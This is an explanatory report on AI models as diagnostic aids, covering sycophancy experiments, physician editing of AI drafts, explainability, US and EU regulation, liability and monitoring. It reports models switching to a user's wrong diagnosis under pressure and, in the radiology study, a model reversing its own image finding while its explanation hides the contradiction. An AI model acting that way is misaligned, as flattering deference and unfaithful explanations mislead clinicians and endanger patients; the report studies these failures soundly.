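GPT-4o was easy to correct but just as easy to mislead, while both were hard to do with GPT-5 with reasoning. For second opinions, I would prefer a model that is hard to correct over one that is easy to mislead, because the physician can still act on her own diagnosis if the model doesn't change its answer. Being hard to correct would be a worse fault in software that passes the model's answer on to an order form or a referral letter.

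Physicians have no reliable rule for how to phrase an objection. GPT-5 without reasoning switched to the wrong diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons for it (46 per cent) than when she merely asserted it (17 per cent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched less often with reasons (43 per cent) than without (74 per cent). All of these models have since been superseded, and a physician can't assume that a new version behaves like the last one.

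### Keeping the second opinion independent

Expressing doubt about the clinician's reasoning helped the models overcome the flawed list. Lopez and colleagues tried adding a statement to the list that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, telling the model that its user was inexperienced, and doing both. With GPT-5 without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash, each change recovered the diagnoses lost to the flawed list. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the statement of doubt raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis slightly above the model's unaided level. None of the changes removed the benefit of a good list.

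The prompts were less effective against the most dangerous suggestions. GPT-5 repeated 41 per cent of the potentially fatal next steps at least once without the prompts, and between 37 and 52 per cent with them.

Another safeguard is to run the model many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated, from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent, while keeping about 73 per cent of the helpful ones. The reduction looks larger than a physician would experience, because the 32.1 per cent counts any suggestion that appeared even once in 20 runs, and she would normally see only one run.

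The simplest protection is for the physician to get the model's answer before telling it anything about her own diagnosis, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that conform easily. To avoid being anchored by the model's answer, she can write her diagnosis in the patient's record first and keep it out of the prompt.

### Wrong suggestions about images

An image should give a model evidence to rely on when its user is wrong. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 vision-language models and 2,122 multiple-choice questions about diagnoses from medical images. It added a wrong answer to each question, worded as if a patient, a medical student or a physician had suggested it. The patient might say they had read it online, and the physician might cite years of experience.

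The table shows four of the models. The fourth column gives the results when the prompt also included one example of blind agreement and one of independent reasoning. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers told the model the right answer after it made a mistake.

| Model | Accuracy without a suggestion | Chose the user's wrong answer | Chose it despite the examples | Corrected its mistake when told the answer |
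|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 59% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 58% | 37% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57% | 46% | 28% | 91% |
| LLaVA-Med | 33% | 99% | 96% | not reported |

These rates of sycophancy are probably higher than they would be in a clinic, because Yuan and colleagues kept only the prompts that had worked in early trials. The models would also have chosen some of the wrong answers without any suggestion. Still, GPT-4.1 changed its original answer in 51 per cent of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 37 per cent.

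GPT-4.1 accepted wrong suggestions far more readily than right corrections. This may be partly because the wrong suggestions came with the question, while the corrections came after GPT-4.1 had committed to an answer. That timing doesn't make every model resist correction, since Gemini and Claude accepted over 90 per cent of the corrections. Sycophancy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be easy to correct.

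Asking a model to reconsider without giving it the answer is also risky. Many models in *EchoBench* changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, much as the model did in the study with Italian exam questions.

Models trained for medicine did not generally do better. LLaVA-Med chose the user's wrong answer 99 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, a general model from the same series. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following. LLaVA-Med also answered "yes" to every question in the X-ray swapping test, so "sycophancy" may not be the right word for its behaviour.

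*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 16 models. Under pressure, medical models abandoned an average of 70.5 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 53.3 per cent for general open models and 43.6 per cent for commercial ones. The researchers built the test from questions on which pressure had already changed some model's answer, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

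The researchers also wrote a prompt that tells the model to summarise the objective evidence, leaving out opinions and appeals, and then answer from that summary. GPT-4o resisted the pressure 69 per cent of the time with this prompt and 27 per cent of the time when told to reason step by step. But the medical model MedDR did worse with the new prompt (35 per cent) than with step-by-step reasoning (56 per cent). A hospital would have to test such a prompt on its own model before relying on it.

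### A false finding from a radiologist

Newer models can still be swayed. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, August 2026) tested four Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model answered from the image alone, then answered again after receiving a false finding, either from a software tool it could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

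Claude Opus 5 had correctly answered 13 of the questions it completed. It gave up 1 of those answers after the tool's false finding and 10 after the radiologist's. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, gave up 15 of its 18 correct answers after the tool's false finding and 16 after the radiologist's.

The difference for Opus 5 is too large to be due to chance, but the word "radiologist" may not have caused it, because the tool's finding arrived as structured data and the radiologist's as ordinary text in the conversation. In the test that varied the label on identical text, LLaVA-Med followed the text as often when it was attributed to a medical student as when it was attributed to a senior radiologist. Roy and colleagues therefore attribute the Opus 5 difference to source and delivery together.

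Some deference would be reasonable here, because radiologists are usually better than these models at reading images, but the explanations are harder to defend. On one chest X-ray, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm kept their normal dome shape. After it was given the false finding, it wrote that the dome was lost and that this agreed with the radiologist, without mentioning that it had earlier written the opposite. When any of the four models abandoned an answer, its explanation almost never noted a conflict, according to the language model that classified the explanations. A radiologist who had mistyped a finding would read such an explanation as confirmation from the image.

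### Editing a draft report

Radiologists can correct a model's draft report by rewriting the text themselves, without getting the model to change its answer. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this in routine care. Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists at a 12-hospital American health system used drafts from a small, purpose-built model to report 11,980 radiographs. They averaged 160 seconds per report, 15.5 per cent less than the 189 seconds for a matched set from before they had the drafts.

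The radiologists' edits amounted to 31 per cent of the draft's length in the median chest report and 63 per cent for other parts of the body. Colleagues who reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as drafts found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without. That is mildly reassuring, though corrections cover only the errors somebody noticed. The radiologists also weren't randomly assigned to use drafts, and could have chosen them for easier images.

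The time saved varies widely. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* reports that the median time for a chest X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal ones. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, one of three radiologists became 27 per cent faster, another became slightly slower, and the overall saving of 8 per cent could have been due to chance.

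A radiologist who signs a normal report after 12 seconds may have checked the image efficiently or trusted the draft. To tell which, researchers have to put errors into the drafts. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot that did this with one radiologist, two residents and 20 chest CT scans. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports, and half of them contained one to three deliberate errors. The median time fell from 573 seconds with a standard template to 435 with the drafts. The final reports averaged 0.38 clinically significant errors with the template and 0.27 with the drafts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

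This result doesn't show whether radiologists catch a draft's mistakes. Only about 15 of the final reports began with a flawed draft, and the error count does not separate mistakes the readers left in from mistakes they added. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was correct. The highlighting draws attention to a false alarm but not to a missed tumour, because the draft has no text about the tumour to highlight. The breast-screening readers overlooked cancers that their AI had left unmarked, which suggests that omissions are the errors to worry about.

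A model's drafts may improve the reports of less experienced radiologists. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists' reports scored 4.36 on average when they revised a model's draft and 4.12 when they wrote their own. A senior radiologist still revised every report before anyone used it.

AI reports still contain errors for a physician to correct. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of unedited AI reports on chest X-rays. Readers judged that the AI had missed findings in 18.5 per cent of their ratings and that radiologists had missed them in 17.8 per cent. But when a draft is about as good as the person revising it, the revision could easily make it worse.

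### When editing doesn't improve the diagnosis

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, that interviews patients but may not give them a diagnosis or advice. The system writes a note with the history, findings, assessment and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician then edits the text and decides whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

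In 60 simulated consultations with patient actors, physicians accepted the message, with or without edits, in 93.3 per cent of cases. Independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing and found that the edits improved them in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. When the same overseeing physicians edited notes by other primary care physicians, without knowing who had written them, their edits improved the diagnoses in 12 cases.

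AMIE's notes left less room for improvement because AMIE usually put the right diagnosis first. Physicians also made many edits for brevity, such as deleting AMIE's reasons for its differential diagnosis, which the independent raters may have valued. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the physicians and raters had different ideas of what the notes were for. The physicians seem to have been good at removing details that AMIE had made up, which they could check against the transcript, but their changes to the diagnosis made it worse more often than better.

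Reviewing a case took about 60 per cent as long as a full text consultation had in an earlier study, and physicians found it mentally tiring. But with this review, a physician saw the diagnosis before the patient did. In the later study by Brodeur and colleagues at a Boston clinic, AMIE gave patients its possible diagnoses directly, and the supervising physician corrected any errors in a conversation immediately afterwards.

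### Correcting a step and running the rest again

Correcting a fact in AMIE's note doesn't correct the reasoning based on it. In one simulated consultation, AMIE missed that a patient had pain in the upper right abdomen, and so it wrote in its note that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A physician who adds the pain to the history also has to find and rewrite everything that followed from the mistake.

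It would be better if the software redid the later parts of the note whenever a physician corrected an earlier one. AMIE's note-writing system already generates the history and findings first, then the assessment, then the plan. A designer could have it pause after the findings, let the physician confirm or change each one, and then generate the assessment only from the approved version.

A physician using a commercial model has to correct its reasoning by starting a separate run, because outsiders generally can't edit the model's hidden reasoning. If she pastes a corrected step into the same conversation, the model receives it as a claim from its user and may defer to it even if it is wrong. A new run that starts from the approved findings at least removes the model's earlier mistake from its input.

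Whether a physician's correction changes the model's answer depends on which step the physician corrects. In the S-Chain study of brain scans, the diagnosis depended on the written descriptions and hardly at all on the boxes, so redrawing a box would have had very little effect. In the experiments with edited reasoning, the small medical models also ignored many edits that changed "right" to "left", the sort of detail a radiologist would want to correct.

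Those experiments used prepared text instead of a physician's live corrections, so they don't show whether physicians would choose the right step to change. *Do I Trust the AI?*, by Xu and colleagues, describes some tools that come closer to live correction. MedRIA suggests questions to ask a patient, and the physician can accept them or add her own. Another tool lets pathologists adjust its recommendations as they move around an image of a tumour. These tools let physicians influence what the model looks for, which is easier to arrange than letting them control how it gets from a finding to a diagnosis.

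Patients at the Boston clinic have already used a simple form of correction. AMIE summarized what it had understood and invited the patient to correct it before it went on to possible diagnoses. This is a sensible place for a check, since patients know their own symptoms best. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the check made the diagnoses more accurate.

Confirming steps would also take time, and a physician who has approved hundreds of correct findings may stop reading them. If she wrongly changes "opacity in the right upper lung" to "clear lungs", a system that faithfully recomputes the answer will carry her mistake into the diagnosis and the plan. The software should keep the model's original finding beside hers and show both diagnoses, so she can see what her correction changed.

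## Must a diagnostic system be explainable to be safe to use?

A physician who accepts a model's diagnosis is responsible for it, so some people think she should use only systems whose reasoning she can inspect. Others think she mainly needs proof that the system works, as she does with a drug. American law favors the first view. It exempts some diagnostic software from review, but only if physicians can check the basis of its advice.

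### Answering for the advice

Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, interviewed seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI system for choosing antibiotics in sepsis. All seven thought physicians should keep making the clinical decisions. Some cited their legal accountability, and a few thought it important to understand how the AI reaches its conclusions.

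Together, these views suggest the best argument for explainability, which is that it is fair to blame someone for a decision only if she was able to judge it. If a colleague advises a physician to treat the man with the cough for tuberculosis, she can ask which finding persuaded him and why he ruled out cancer. If she can't get an answer, she can only follow the advice or reject it, and she can't explain the choice to the patient, who has to decide whether to have a biopsy.

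The conflict gets harder to resolve as models improve. *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (Bjerring and Busch, 2020) argues that physicians will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with AI's once it is more accurate than they are, even though they can't understand how it works.

Patients seem to want both accuracy and explanations. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) describes a dermatology survey in which patients gave explainability more weight than accuracy (26.6 against 20.6 per cent). But when members of a British citizens' jury had to choose between a more accurate and a more explainable system for healthcare, 86 to 92 per cent chose the more accurate one.

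It is reasonable to require that a physician be able to inspect the medical evidence for a language model's diagnosis. She can often do this, for example by opening the laboratory report. Evidence is also most of what she gets from a colleague, whose account of his own thinking may be a justification he made up afterwards. No current language model could meet a requirement that she be able to inspect its actual reasoning, because she cannot follow the computation and the model's written reasons may not describe it.

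### Proof that it works

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that the available methods can't reliably explain an individual answer, and that such explanations may falsely reassure clinicians. They wanted to rely on rigorous testing instead, though they thought explanations could help developers find faults.

Physicians have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work. They used aspirin for pain for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, and how lithium stabilizes mood is still uncertain. Convincing explanations, meanwhile, have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from coming back, until a series of clinical trials showed that this theory was wrong.

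On this view, choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand harms patients. If an opaque model correctly diagnoses 95 patients in 100 and an explainable one 90, the explainable one misdiagnoses five more people.

This argument's weak point is that physicians may not use both systems equally well. The earlier formula, accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r, shows how much this could affect accuracy. Suppose physicians follow the opaque model in 75 per cent of the cases it gets right (a) and find the correct diagnosis in 20 per cent of the cases it gets wrong (r), while the figures for the explainable model are 90 and 40 per cent.

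| | Model alone | Physician with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 95% | 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 72% |
| Explainable model | 90% | 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 85% |

In this example, patients do better with the less accurate model, but only if explanations affect physicians as much as the example assumes. No medical experiment has shown that they do. Because this also needs testing, the argument for testing has to cover the physician and the model together. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 AI devices authorized in the United States, of which only 22 had been through a randomized controlled trial.

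Language models are also harder to test than drugs. A drug is a fixed substance intended for specific conditions, whereas a language model accepts any question in any wording, and its supplier can replace it within months. Changing even one word can alter the diagnosis, as Vohra found with Claude. A test therefore has to specify the version, the prompt, the kind of patient and the task, and the result may not hold if any of these changes. Trials take so long to run and publish that someone who relies on testing alone will usually have good evidence only about old models.

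### Models that are interpretable by construction

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* distinguishes explainability built into an algorithm from explainability approximated afterwards with another method. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for built-in explainability. She reasoned that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong about the model in some cases, because if it always matched, the model would be unnecessary, and that the user doesn't know which cases those are. Rudin also disputed that opaque models are generally more accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and test results.

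The best-known medical example is from Caruana and colleagues (2015), on predicting deaths from pneumonia. Models trained on past patients predicted that people with asthma were less likely to die. This was true, but only because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used such predictions to decide whom to send home could have killed people. In a transparent model, a physician can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk and correct it.

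The prediction was accurate for patients who got the usual care, and the mistake was to use it for a different decision. Testing the model for that decision would have exposed the problem, but reading the model exposes it sooner and puts no patient at risk.

Nobody can read a language model with billions of parameters in this way. The closest option is probably to divide the work. A language model could extract the findings from the notes (three weeks of cough, failed antibiotics, night sweats, weight loss), the physician could check them against the record, and a short published scoring rule could turn them into a ranking. The reasons given for the ranking would then be the actual ones, because the rule alone produces it. But someone would have to write a rule for every disease. If the man had a rare fungal infection that no rule covered, the system could not suggest it, and one of the main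 reasons to use a language model is that it can suggest diseases a physician has not thought of.

### What American law requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, in the United States. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support software from this regulation if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets these conditions, which are binding law, but the interpretation itself is not binding. Where possible, the examples in the table adapt the FDA's examples to the man with the cough.

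| To be exempt, the software must | Example that fits | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or sensor | It uses the radiologist's written report | It reads the X-ray itself |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | It uses symptoms, test results and guidelines | It relies on information from sources nobody can verify |
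| Support or give recommendations to a health professional | It ranks pneumonia, tuberculosis and cancer for the physician | It gives a diagnosis to the patient |
| Enable the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on it | It shows the findings, the guideline and any missing data | It sounds an alarm for sepsis |

Software must meet all four conditions to be exempt from regulation as a medical device. A vision-language model that diagnoses from an X-ray is therefore a device, however good its explanations are, but a text-only model can be exempt even if it works from a description of the same X-ray.

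The FDA published its current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. One of the two main changes from the 2022 version concerns urgent decisions. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, software for time-critical decisions failed the condition about supporting a professional under the 2022 version. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the FDA now considers urgency under the condition about independent review instead. The result is often the same, because the FDA thinks a physician in a hurry is unlikely to have time for a review. Software that predicts a heart attack or stroke within 24 hours is still a device.

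The other change concerns software that gives a single answer. Such software normally still fails the condition about supporting a professional, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA's examples include a program that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This exception is hard to apply to a diagnostic model, because a model that wrongly rules out tuberculosis and cancer will also present pneumonia as the only reasonable answer. Someone other than the model has to establish in advance when it may give a single diagnosis.

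The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), concludes that more products can now reach the market without FDA review. The government can still remove the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What counts as an independent review

The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the review condition by stating who the software is for and what information it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant findings and anything missing or unexpected. The most important information should come first.

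The guidance sensibly combines the case for explanation with the case for testing, but it doesn't address whether the reasons a system gives are the ones it used. It comes closest where it points out that physicians benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. A conventional program that does this matching can show exactly which criteria the patient met, but a language model can write the same list without having used it to reach the diagnosis.

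The condition also concerns what the developer intends and enables, not what physicians do, so a developer could meet it with software whose mistakes most physicians miss. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but its guidance sets no minimum share of errors that physicians must catch.

### What European law requires

European law has no comparable exemption for software whose reasons a physician can review. Software sold for diagnosing patients generally needs certification under the Medical Device Regulation, which is why Prof. Valmed is certified. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, and Hekler and Buettner count most healthcare AI, including diagnostic support, as high-risk.

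Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires the provider to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks, how well it works for particular groups of patients, and what data it needs. The instructions also have to describe any technical means of explaining the output. But the Act doesn't require a system to give a faithful explanation of every diagnosis.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. It also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is a modest safeguard, given that physicians in Pakistan with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when they received flawed advice.

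Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it doesn't cover most diagnostic devices. It applies to the systems listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices are classed as high-risk under Annex I, which lists product safety laws. Emergency triage is in Annex III, so a patient whom an AI system put at the back of the queue may have this right, but a patient whom a certified X-ray tool misdiagnosed does not. Patients who have the right can get an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, which is much less than an account of the model's computation.

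The high-risk duties don't apply to diagnostic devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, moved their start to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products and 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

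The same amendment could weaken the duties before they start. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify which requirements it will limit where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. Transparency and human oversight are both candidates. The overall level of protection must not fall, so the limits may only remove duplicate paperwork, but their effect won't be known until the Commission decides.

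The Act's high-risk rules do not apply to a system placed on the market before they take effect unless its design later changes significantly. Replacing the underlying language model would presumably count as such a change, so a supplier could have a reason to keep an old model in use. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The amended Act also requires organizations, including hospitals, to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that those using high-risk systems still face more specific requirements on competence and training.

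### Do physicians who see the reasons catch the errors?

Both sets of rules rely on an informed physician to stop a wrong diagnosis before it harms the patient. The experiments give little evidence that physicians will do so. Seeing GPT-4's chain of thought did not visibly help radiologists reject its wrong diagnoses, and physicians who consulted CORA often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

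The FDA recognizes automation bias, including the failure to act because the software gave no prompt. It links the problem mainly to urgency, since people under time pressure can't consider other information. Time pressure probably makes automation bias worse, but having time is not enough to prevent it. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, which is far longer than many real consultations.

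The assumption holds better for some errors than for others. Physicians who edited AMIE's notes were good at removing invented details but tended to make the diagnosis worse. Reviewers seem to catch a false statement about the record more easily than a bad judgement based on true statements, and a diagnosis is mostly judgement.

A regulator could have each product's developer test the assumption that physicians will catch the software's errors. The developer would give physicians a realistic workload that included 100 cases in which the software is wrong, and count how many of those they diagnosed correctly. If they got 70 right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their accuracy would run from about 60 to 79 per cent. Comparing them with a second group working without the software would show whether the software had made physicians worse at these cases. This test would cost far less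 than a trial that measured patients' health.

### One missed case of tuberculosis

Suppose the man with the cough returns no better after a week of antibiotics. His physician is running 40 minutes late. She pastes her notes into a text-only model her hospital bought, and it diagnoses bacterial pneumonia. The rationale is well written and cites the fever, the cough and the opacity in the X-ray report, but leaves out the weight loss and the failed antibiotics. She reads it for 15 seconds and prescribes another antibiotic. Two months later, another hospital finds tuberculosis. By then he has lost part of his lung function and infected his wife.

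Liability varies by country and by American state, but under the usual principles of negligence the physician is the easiest person to sue. A court would ask whether she did what a reasonably competent physician would have done. Tuberculosis was an obvious possibility, she had all the relevant facts, and a sputum test would have been simple. The model's rationale is a poor defence and could count against her, because a careful reader would have noticed what it left out.

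A hospital may be liable for its employees' mistakes. It may also have been negligent itself if it introduced the model without checking it, or gave physicians too little time to review the output properly.

A claim against the developer is harder. The patient would have to show that the software was defective or lacked adequate warnings, and that this caused the harm. American courts have not always treated software as a product under product liability law, and the developer would argue that a trained professional stood between its software and the patient. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. It also helps injured people obtain evidence and, in some complex cases, prove a defect.

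An exemption from FDA regulation does not protect a developer from being sued, but qualifying for one may help its defense. To qualify, the developer has to intend that physicians will not rely primarily on the software. If a physician does, the developer can cite that stated intent in court. The physician is then legally responsible for a review that the hospital's schedule and the software's persuasive text made unlikely.

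If the physician forgot to include the failed antibiotics in her notes, the fault is mostly hers, but if she included them and the model regularly ignores failed treatment, the case against the developer is stronger. To find out which happened, investigators need the exact input, the output, the model version and any diagnosis she recorded beforehand. The model's rationale is not enough, because it may not describe what led the model to diagnose pneumonia.

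She could also be liable for ignoring the model. If it had suggested tuberculosis and she had stayed with pneumonia, the patient's lawyer would ask why she dismissed a system that is right more often than most physicians. As models improve, the duty that Bjerring and Busch describe could become a legal standard. Here the safest response to either answer from the model is to order the sputum test, but many disagreements can't be resolved so easily.

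### Limits on use and monitoring after release

A hospital can depend less on physicians' vigilance by limiting what a model may do. For instance, it could allow second opinions on adults with a cough and exclude children, emergencies and images. Limits built into the software are stronger than limits in the instructions, because a physician can type anything into a chat window. For example, the software could require the patient's age and treatment so far before returning a diagnosis.

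Monitoring can show whether a model still works after release. Suppose a hospital reviews 100 of its model's diagnoses a month. The model is normally wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and the hospital investigates if it finds 10 or more errors. The chance of a false alarm in a normal month is about 3 per cent. If the error rate doubles to 10 per cent, the hospital has only a 55 per cent chance of noticing in the first month. If it instead reviews 400 diagnoses a month and investigates at 30 or more errors, its chance of noticing rises to about 96 per cent.

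Finding out which diagnoses were wrong is harder. Another hospital discovered the man's tuberculosis two months later, and a reviewer who saw only the first physician's notes might have agreed with her. Monitoring therefore has to include following at least some patients long enough to learn what they had, and somebody has to be in charge of it. Hekler and Buettner note that the Epic Sepsis Model was exempt decision support and needed no review beforehand, and that its failures were found only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. The current FDA guidance treats software that sounds an alarm for sepsis as a device.

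Hekler and Buettner describe a draft FDA guidance from January 2025 that strengthens monitoring of AI devices after release. Exempt software is not a device, so its developer avoids both this monitoring and the review before release. The physician's own review is then the main safeguard for these products. In Europe, providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan that monitoring.

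### Review that loosens in stages

Another approach relies on an AI system's track record instead of its reasons, and loosens physician review as that record grows. Suppose a state lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the system's decisions afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample.

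Such stages can miss rare mistakes. If the AI makes a serious mistake with 1 patient in 100, the chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients is 37 per cent. The chance of seeing none in the first 500 is below 1 per cent, but most of those patients would have received their prescription before anyone reviewed it. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 500 patients is 61 per cent. That risk may be acceptable for creams on a short list, because few mistakes would do lasting harm.

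Diagnosis would need longer stages. If 1 in 200 patients with a cough has tuberculosis or lung cancer, the first 100 patients will probably include neither, and a model that always answered "viral infection" could pass the first stage. Counting serious cases would be better than counting patients, but a hospital that wanted to see the model handle 50 serious cases would need about 10,000 patients, with a physician approving every diagnosis until then. Testing the model first on old records with confirmed diagnoses would shorten the wait, though those records also contain the questions an earlier physician thought to ask.

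The reviewers are also prone to automation bias. A physician who approves 100 sensible prescriptions in a row may not look closely at the next one, and her approvals would make the system's record look better than it is. For part of the sample, reviewers could make their own decision before seeing the AI's, which would give the hospital an independent comparison. If the supplier changes the model, the hospital should restart the count from zero unless the new version does at least as well on the same past records.
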